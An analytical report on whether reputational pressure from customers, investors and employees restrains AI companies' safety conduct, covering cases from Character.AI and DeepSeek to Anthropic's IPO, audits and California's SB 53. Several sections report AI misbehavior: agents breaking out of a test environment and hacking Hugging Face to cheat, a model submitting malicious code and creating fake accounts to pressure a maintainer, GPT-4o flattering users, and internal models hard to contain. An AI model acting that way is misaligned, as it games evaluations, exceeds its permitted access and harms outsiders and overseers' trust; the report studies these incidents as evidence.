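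Surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, suggest that one company's crash can hurt the others. The share of American drivers who said they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent just after Uber's crash. But it barely changed after Cruise's accident, going from 68 percent in early 2023 to 66 percent a year later. People may have learned to tell the companies apart, or most may never have heard of Cruise.

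### Character.AI's collapse

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued the company, alleging that her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. Other families sued over suicides and self-harm, as CBS News reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026.

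In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reports that the winning bid for its brand, apps and AI models was worth just over $32 million, about 3 percent of the company's 2023 valuation. Disney is paying another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology. The $32 million deal includes $24.7 million in cash and covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the cash comes to about $1.18 per account.

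Character.AI's own explanation for its bankruptcy is financial and legal, although the bankruptcy looks like the ruin that defenders of reputation would predict for a company that harms its customers. In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Lawsuits and investigations are legal costs, not reputational losses. The same filing describes "a large and engaged user base", which a company would hardly claim if distrust had driven its users away.

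*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) puts more weight on the cost of running the business. Character.AI was burning through cash even after it had made its product worse to save money. It had also lost its founders, whom Google hired in August 2024, two months before the Florida lawsuit. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the deal, which included a license to Character.AI's technology.

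The sale price is also a poor measure of lost trust, because any buyer takes on a business that officials are watching closely. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions on the sale, none of which appeared in the draft contract. The case is better evidence for the power of lawsuits and regulators than for that of reputation. Their power is also limited, since a bankrupt company can't pay much in damages.

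### A fault that customers liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version praised almost anything they wrote, including bad ideas and apparent delusions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's explanation shows how customers can cause a fault as well as correct it. The update had relied too heavily on users' immediate reactions, such as whether they gave an answer a thumbs-up. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

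The episode didn't noticeably slow ChatGPT's growth. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and 700 million in early August. When it replaced GPT-4o with a newer, less flattering model that month, so many users objected that it restored the old one for paying customers. Some valued GPT-4o's warmth, which isn't the same as flattery. Still, a company that gives customers what they want may not satisfy the people who worry about them.

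### Leaks

In January 2025, just as the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for a cheap and capable chatbot, the security firm Wiz found one of its databases open to anyone on the internet. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz contacted the company.

Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app the day after Wiz published its findings about the leak. But the regulator had already asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data, and found the answers inadequate. Australia and Taiwan banned the app from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. These governments were mainly worried about data going to China, and would probably have acted even without the leak.

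SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI and chip industries, found in July 2025 that traffic to DeepSeek's own service had fallen since its launch, while use of its models on other companies' servers had grown almost 20-fold. SemiAnalysis attributed the shift to DeepSeek's slow service. Privacy concerns could also explain it, because a business that runs the model elsewhere doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data. Either way, distrust of the company did little to stop people using its models.

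OpenAI had a smaller leak on March 20, 2023, when a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed some payment details of 1.2 percent of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. At the end of the month, Italy ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the leak among other concerns. ChatGPT returned to Italy four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to keep their chats out of training. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that worldwide visits to ChatGPT's website still rose in April.

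Businesses were more cautious than the public. In May 2023, Samsung restricted chatbots at work after employees pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. The mistake was Samsung's, but it showed what worried large customers, and in August OpenAI launched a business version with a promise not to train on customers' data. The threat of losing sales did improve a company's conduct in this case, though the protection went first to the customers with the largest contracts.

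### AI agents that attacked outsiders

A new kind of failure occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the U.S. National Security Agency, lists this among the summer's alarming events.

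Anthropic had similar trouble. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so customers could reasonably expect the product they buy to behave better. That same month, Philadelphia police received a false homicide tip that they say came from an Anthropic model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

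Sales figures give only a rough idea of how customers reacted. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion, or $5.4 billion a month, in July 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the whole third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so sales may hardly have grown in August and September. However, one strong month can inflate annualized revenue.

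Anthropic's slowdown just after a series of incidents may not have been caused by damage to its reputation from them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives other reasons: people disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI released an impressive one, and business may be slower in summer. It also cites data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model, which concern trust but have nothing to do with rogue agents. Moreover, Anthropic lost ground that quarter to OpenAI, whose agents had hacked Hugging Face.

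This comparison weakens the case that customers will restrain AI companies. If Mowshowitz is right, enough customers responded to a better model to affect Anthropic's growth within three months, so difficulty switching probably doesn't explain why customers stay after an incident. They seem to have reacted more to quality than to misconduct. The victims in these incidents were outsiders, and customers in other industries have usually done little to protect outsiders either.

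The companies reacted in September, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok, agreed publicly that the industry needed to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised independent evaluators the same access as employees and the freedom to publish their findings. The companies' motives may have included fear of the technology and a wish to influence regulation, as well as concern for their reputations.

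### What defying the Pentagon cost Anthropic

In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which keeps many defense contractors from using its products in their government work. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated illegally, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

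Early forecasts were bleak. Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars (MLex, *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*). Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, predicted that businesses would put their "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic (*Anthropic's Pentagon Standoff Threatens IPO Momentum, Wall Street Warns*, 2026).

Anthropic's total sales show no sign of this. Its annualized revenue was about $14 billion in February and more than four times as high by July. Investors valued the company at $380 billion shortly before the order, and by September they expected it to sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Anthropic may well have lost government contractors as customers and gained many more customers elsewhere. It might have grown even faster without the dispute, but there is no way to check.

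Anthropic did gain some customers because of the dispute, in the clearest case of people switching AI companies on principle. On February 27, the day of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often the next day, while downloads of Claude rose by 51 percent. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

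The money involved was probably small. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so losing a great many in a weekend would have had little effect. Consumers also matter less to Anthropic, which gets about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses, according to PitchBook (2026). PitchBook estimated in June that existing customers were spending at least 40 percent more than a year earlier, after subtracting the spending lost from those who had left. Businesses that already used Claude evidently kept using it, although most of the increase must have come from better models and new uses, not from admiration for Anthropic's stance.

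The dispute also shows that a company's reputation for safety depends on who is judging it. Anthropic's refusal made it look principled to some consumers but unreliable to the Pentagon. A company in this position can't keep everyone's trust, so it has to decide whose it needs most.

### Whether customers and recruits choose careful companies

Business buyers say they care about safety. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 AI decision-makers in which 55 percent named reliability and false answers as a leading obstacle to using AI, and 53 percent named privacy and security. Nguyen reports that executives want assurance that AI is controllable before they defend it to their boards and regulators. Most of these concerns are about harm to the buyer rather than to third parties.

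Anthropic has done well with these buyers. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and has an interest in the result, but even Menlo attributes much of the rise to Claude's skill at writing code. Anthropic's safety record may have helped it win over cautious purchasing departments, but these figures don't show how much of the rise, if any, came from that rather than from a better product.

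The evidence about recruits is a little stronger, because some have given their reasons. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. But that ratio compares a small, fast-growing company with a larger one, and SignalFire didn't separate the effect of safety from that of pay, culture or the value of shares. Companies that need scarce researchers still have good reason to care about their reputation among them.

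A company's reputation for safety can attract researchers who later resign over its safety work. The State of AI describes Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation and later resigned. Coxon called the safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. If many recruits came to agree, Anthropic could lose the recruiting advantage that Leike's move illustrates.

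### What Anthropic tells investors about its reputation

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has about 90 pages on risks, including that its reputation could suffer if its models do harm or if it is seen as too cautious. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them, as ABC News reports. Its views on safety could also bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Anthropic also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts.

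Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning doesn't mean they expect the harm to happen. Other AI companies give similar warnings. Gizmodo notes that SpaceX's prospectus mentions a possible "user or advertiser backlash" over sexual or exploitative images from Grok. But Anthropic may have more to lose than most. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst treats rogue AI as an operational risk that could damage businesses' trust, and says safety is central to Anthropic's brand. Carmakers known for quality lost more customers after recalls than other carmakers did, and the same could happen to an AI company known for caution.

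In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to everybody else. A prospectus is meant for investors, so this is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic does warn in the filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, in which case much of the cost would fall on the victims.

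Researchers will finally be able to run event studies on a leading AI company that earns almost all its income from AI once the company's shares are trading.

### Whether people tell AI companies apart

The public doesn't trust AI companies much. Trent (2026) reports in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* that about 15 percent of Americans trust them to decide how the technology is developed and used, but doesn't name the poll. Nguyen writes that mistrust has reached a record high, citing an August Pew Research Center survey. That survey found young adults increasingly worried that AI would take jobs, a fear that no company can calm by preventing leaks or accidents.

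Trent argues that people treat AI as a single thing. They read that "AI agents go rogue", not that one company's agents did, so careful companies suffer for the failures of careless ones. If this is right, companies share much of the reputational loss from an accident, which gives the careless company less reason to prevent it.

The polls ask about "AI companies" as a group, so they don't show whether people who distrust the industry think some companies are much worse than others. A better test is whether a company's competitors lose or gain customers after its failures. The rise in fear after Uber's crash suggests that the crash hurt its competitors too. Waymo's growth after Cruise's suspension and the downloads of Claude in February 2026 suggest that people do tell companies apart when the difference is easy to see and another product is available.

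Customers can't easily compare companies' failures in internal testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agents that attacked outsiders in the same summer, and few customers could judge which company had been more careless. An independent evaluator could tell them, but evaluators face distrust too. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Bradley Olson (2026) reports that critics object to the financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident.

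Distrust of the whole industry also makes it harder for companies to get credit for restraint. When the four leaders called for a slowdown in September, the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals would also be good for his business. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has repeatedly dismissed such calls as attempts at "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies want rules that protect them from competition. A better safety record than its competitors' may win a company some contracts and recruits, but so far it hasn't persuaded these critics that the company wants rules for the public's sake.

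## Whether AI companies' safety reputations match their conduct

A reputation for safety makes a company more careful only if the reputation suffers when the company becomes less careful. The leading AI companies have weakened several safety promises in recent years, so we can look for signs that customers or investors trusted them less afterward.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped the promise on February 24, 2026. It still commits to the safeguards it already has, but it describes the plans in its new safety roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and grades its own progress toward them.

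Anthropic's main reason was competition. Semafor reports that one executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also had trouble telling whether a model was dangerous enough to trigger the promise. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer studies didn't establish that the risk was high. According to GovAI, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to pause.

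Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, warned in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that weaker promises speed up the race, which in turn leads companies to weaken their promises further.

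The promise had always been weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025. GovAI writes that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and failed to correct people who believed it. Anthropic's reputation therefore rested for more than a year on a firmer promise than it had made.

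GovAI eventually took a fairly positive view of the change, because it prefers an honest weak promise to a strong one that the company won't keep. But GovAI also notes that while the promise stood, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly official intervention. Now Anthropic can publish a report admitting that the risk is too high, release the model anyway, and expect a milder reaction. In the race models, this means Anthropic has reduced the reputational loss it would suffer from such a release.

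Customers didn't visibly object to the new policy, and Anthropic's sales kept growing quickly. A few days after Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise, its dispute with the Pentagon set off the rush to download Claude and gave the company a reputation for principle among consumers. Most of these consumers had probably never heard of the promise. They also had little selfish reason to care, since Anthropic hadn't weakened the safeguards on the products they used.

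### The statement before Anthropic's share sale

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that can improve itself, and conclude that the company "is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. The signers include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and some people who want AI built as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

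The list of signers is good evidence that many experts distrust Anthropic, but weaker evidence about how the company behaves. The signers disagree so much about AI that they are unlikely to mean the same thing by "safe", and some, such as Igor Babuschkin, run AI companies of their own. The most serious charge doesn't depend on who signed, because Anthropic does warn that self-improving AI could escape human control, and it is building AI that helps build better AI.

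Amodei answers that Anthropic is going more slowly than it could. In a television interview on the first day of trading, he compared AI's help with research to a car that lets a driver go 200 miles per hour instead of 60. He said Anthropic would go only 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models properly (Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Even 90 would be 50 percent faster than before. If Anthropic's progress has doubled, as METR estimates, the equivalent speed would be 120.

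Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed 17 percent above their initial price of $83, even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). This raised the company's value from $1.5 trillion to about $1.75 trillion.

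The rise doesn't prove that the statement cost Anthropic nothing. An event study needs a record of earlier trading, and these shares had none. Investors had expected a valuation of about $2 trillion in September. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, mentions other reasons for caution, including a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia and the debt companies are taking on to build data centers. The statement also contained little news, because Anthropic had announced its policy change nine months earlier and had already warned investors about existential risk in its prospectus.

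### Google's promise not to build weapons

Other companies besides Anthropic have abandoned well-known promises. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all once banned military uses of their AI and have gradually reversed that policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google's case is useful because its parent company, Alphabet, already had publicly traded shares.

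In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both promises on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security.

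Alphabet's shares fell about 7 percent the next day, but it had also just reported disappointing cloud sales and plans to spend about $75 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025. Either could easily explain the fall. Google's cloud business then grew quickly for the rest of the year, so business customers don't seem to have left in large numbers.

In this case, employees' distrust led Google to make a promise but didn't stop the company from later dropping it. Dropping it may even have helped Google's reputation with one important customer, the Pentagon, which wants suppliers that don't restrict how it uses their products. Anthropic found this out a year later.

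### What Anthropic disclosed about its own speed

Broken promises are at least public. It is harder for customers to notice when a company describes its own risks too favorably.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was a speedup factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

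Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at which AI compresses two years of progress into one, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters even though it is trivial as a measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says the models may already have crossed an early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it said it based this on what it expected from future models and not on what it had seen so far.

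Unlike Volkswagen's false explanations to regulators, Anthropic's public statement was consistent with the company's best guess. But it left out a doubt that readers would have wanted to know about, which made Anthropic look further from a threshold in its own policy.

METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's previous report in May and found its evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests.

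Readers can't check much of METR's November assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The redactions covered an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow AI research, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He may well be right, in which case the race itself limits what outsiders can learn, because the evidence that best shows how fast a company is moving is also the most useful to its competitors.

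Anthropic has also published facts that hurt its reputation. In its August report, it disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, according to a security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also described unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, an incident Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A competitor with the same failures and no such report would look safer than Anthropic. Judging companies by their known failures can therefore penalize the ones that look hardest for them.

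### Independent ratings and public standing

Independent ratings could correct this by also crediting companies for what they disclose. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. Its reviewers grade companies on areas such as risk assessment and safety frameworks.

In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The reviewers thought even the strongest companies lacked the safeguards and independent oversight that such powerful systems need. In the July 2026 edition, xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Mistral came last, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh.

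Ideally, we would compare these grades with public trust in each company, but most polls cover AI as a whole. For example, an NBC News poll reported by Fortune (2026) found that 26 percent of registered American voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively. The behavior of customers and investors is a rough substitute for polls about each company.

By this measure, a bad grade seems to do a company little harm. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, the same value Anthropic reached on its first day of trading. SpaceX also has a successful rocket business, so the comparison is loose. DeepSeek received its failing grade after a year in which other companies greatly expanded their use of its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have good grades by the industry's standards, and many customers. But they also make some of the best models and can afford large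 safety teams, so we can't tell from their success whether customers reward safety.

Customers may have good reasons to ignore the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the index penalizes companies that let others download and modify their models. Mistral says its business customers can build the safety controls they need. That defense is reasonable for a bank, but not for a criminal who wants a model without controls. The institute isn't a neutral judge, since its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic. Grading published policies may also give companies too much credit for writing them well.

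### Models that customers never use

Customers mostly judge AI companies by the models they can use, but some of the most dangerous models may never reach them. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

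OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back. Both answers are more candid than a denial. Withholding a dangerous model may be the responsible choice, but a company can still use that model to develop the next one.

Reputation has little influence over how a company uses an internal model. Customers can't boycott a model that isn't for sale, and they may not know it exists. If the model escapes or sabotages the company's research, most of the people harmed are likely to be outside the company. Employees are the main group who both know about these models and can punish the company by leaving.

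Outsiders who look only at public models can also misjudge how fast a company is moving. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models are consistent with a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, but when the internal models are added, it looks as if progress has sped up. METR knew when several unreleased models had become available to Anthropic's employees, but it neither asked for nor received access to the models.

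Anthropic has promised to cover internal models in its risk reports if it decides that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. GovAI said in March that no other leading AI company was doing this in a structured way. But Anthropic makes that decision itself, and outsiders can't question the omission of a model they have never heard of.

### Employees who stay silent

In a Movchan Agency survey reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82 percent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent fear of losing shares in their company.

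The 82 percent figure is poor evidence about safety at the leading AI companies. Movchan published the survey on its own blog, and "AI workers" could mean anyone from a researcher at OpenAI to a salesperson at a small chatbot company. To generalize from it, we would need to know how many people Movchan surveyed and how it found them. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so an employee who once kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration would count toward the 82 percent.

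Even if the figure were accurate, employees would still raise many concerns. Suppose each employee who notices a skipped safety test has an 82 percent chance of staying silent, independently of the others. If two employees notice it, the chance that at least one speaks up is only 33 percent, but if ten notice it, the chance is 86 percent. The chance would be lower if they all feared the same manager. Customers would still not learn of a concern raised in a meeting unless somebody also disclosed it outside the company.

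Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on social media in September 2026, saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). The post started a debate across the industry, but it described the companies' priorities only in general terms. A customer would learn more from a specific account of a test that one of them had skipped.

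AI companies have sometimes used legal agreements to keep departing employees from criticizing them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and threatened to take back their shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post, alleges that Anthropic also put secret non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and stopped only after the criticism of OpenAI. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its agreements had contained such clauses and said that the people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. In both cases, bad publicity improved the company's conduct, but this depended on someone being willing to publicize the practice.

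### Outside auditors

Under the White House Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. An auditor who can see all of a company's test results makes it much harder for the company to publish only the good ones, which is one of the cheapest ways to look safe without spending on safety.

However, a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, whereas officials chose Volkswagen's monitor. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, a company may be able to negotiate what its auditor examines, and could leave out internal models.

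The auditor's right to publish matters as much as its access. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it didn't, and it removed nothing. If it had used its veto, readers might never have learned that a critical review existed. For the November assessment, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything important. A company can grant this right without revealing trade secrets, and it prevents readers from mistaking a censored review for a complete one. Readers still have to trust the auditor's judgment about the evidence they can't see.

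### Incident reports

A law that requires companies to report serious incidents takes away the option of hiding a failure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but being caught hiding an incident could also damage the company's relationship with officials.

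These reports do little for a company's reputation with customers, because California exempts them from its public records law and publishes only anonymized summaries. In the invented race model, a reporting law made companies more careful because it helped people trace accidents to the company at fault. Customers who read that an unnamed company had an accident can only distrust the whole industry. But confidentiality may lead companies to report more, because they don't expect bad publicity. A compromise would be to name the company once it has had time to fix the problem.

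Incident reporting also can't reveal problems a company hasn't noticed, such as Anthropic's eleven-month gap. It may also discourage a company from looking for problems it would have to report.

SB 53 also addresses broken promises. It requires companies to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine those that don't follow their own. This makes it riskier to ignore a published promise, but a company can still weaken the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations, so it's unclear whether the state could enforce the more ambitious goals Anthropic advertises elsewhere.

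### Protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection makes it harder for a company to silence employees with money or threats. Under SB 53, a company can't punish employees responsible for managing serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Their reports could expose skipped tests and dangerous internal models before an accident, which incident reporting usually can't do.

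The protection is narrow and may not cover an outside contractor, or an engineer who works on new capabilities and happens to notice a skipped test. It also does not fully address the fear that employees in the Movchan survey mentioned most often. A court can order a company to take back an employee it fired illegally, but it is much harder to prove that a competitor refused to hire her because she once spoke up.
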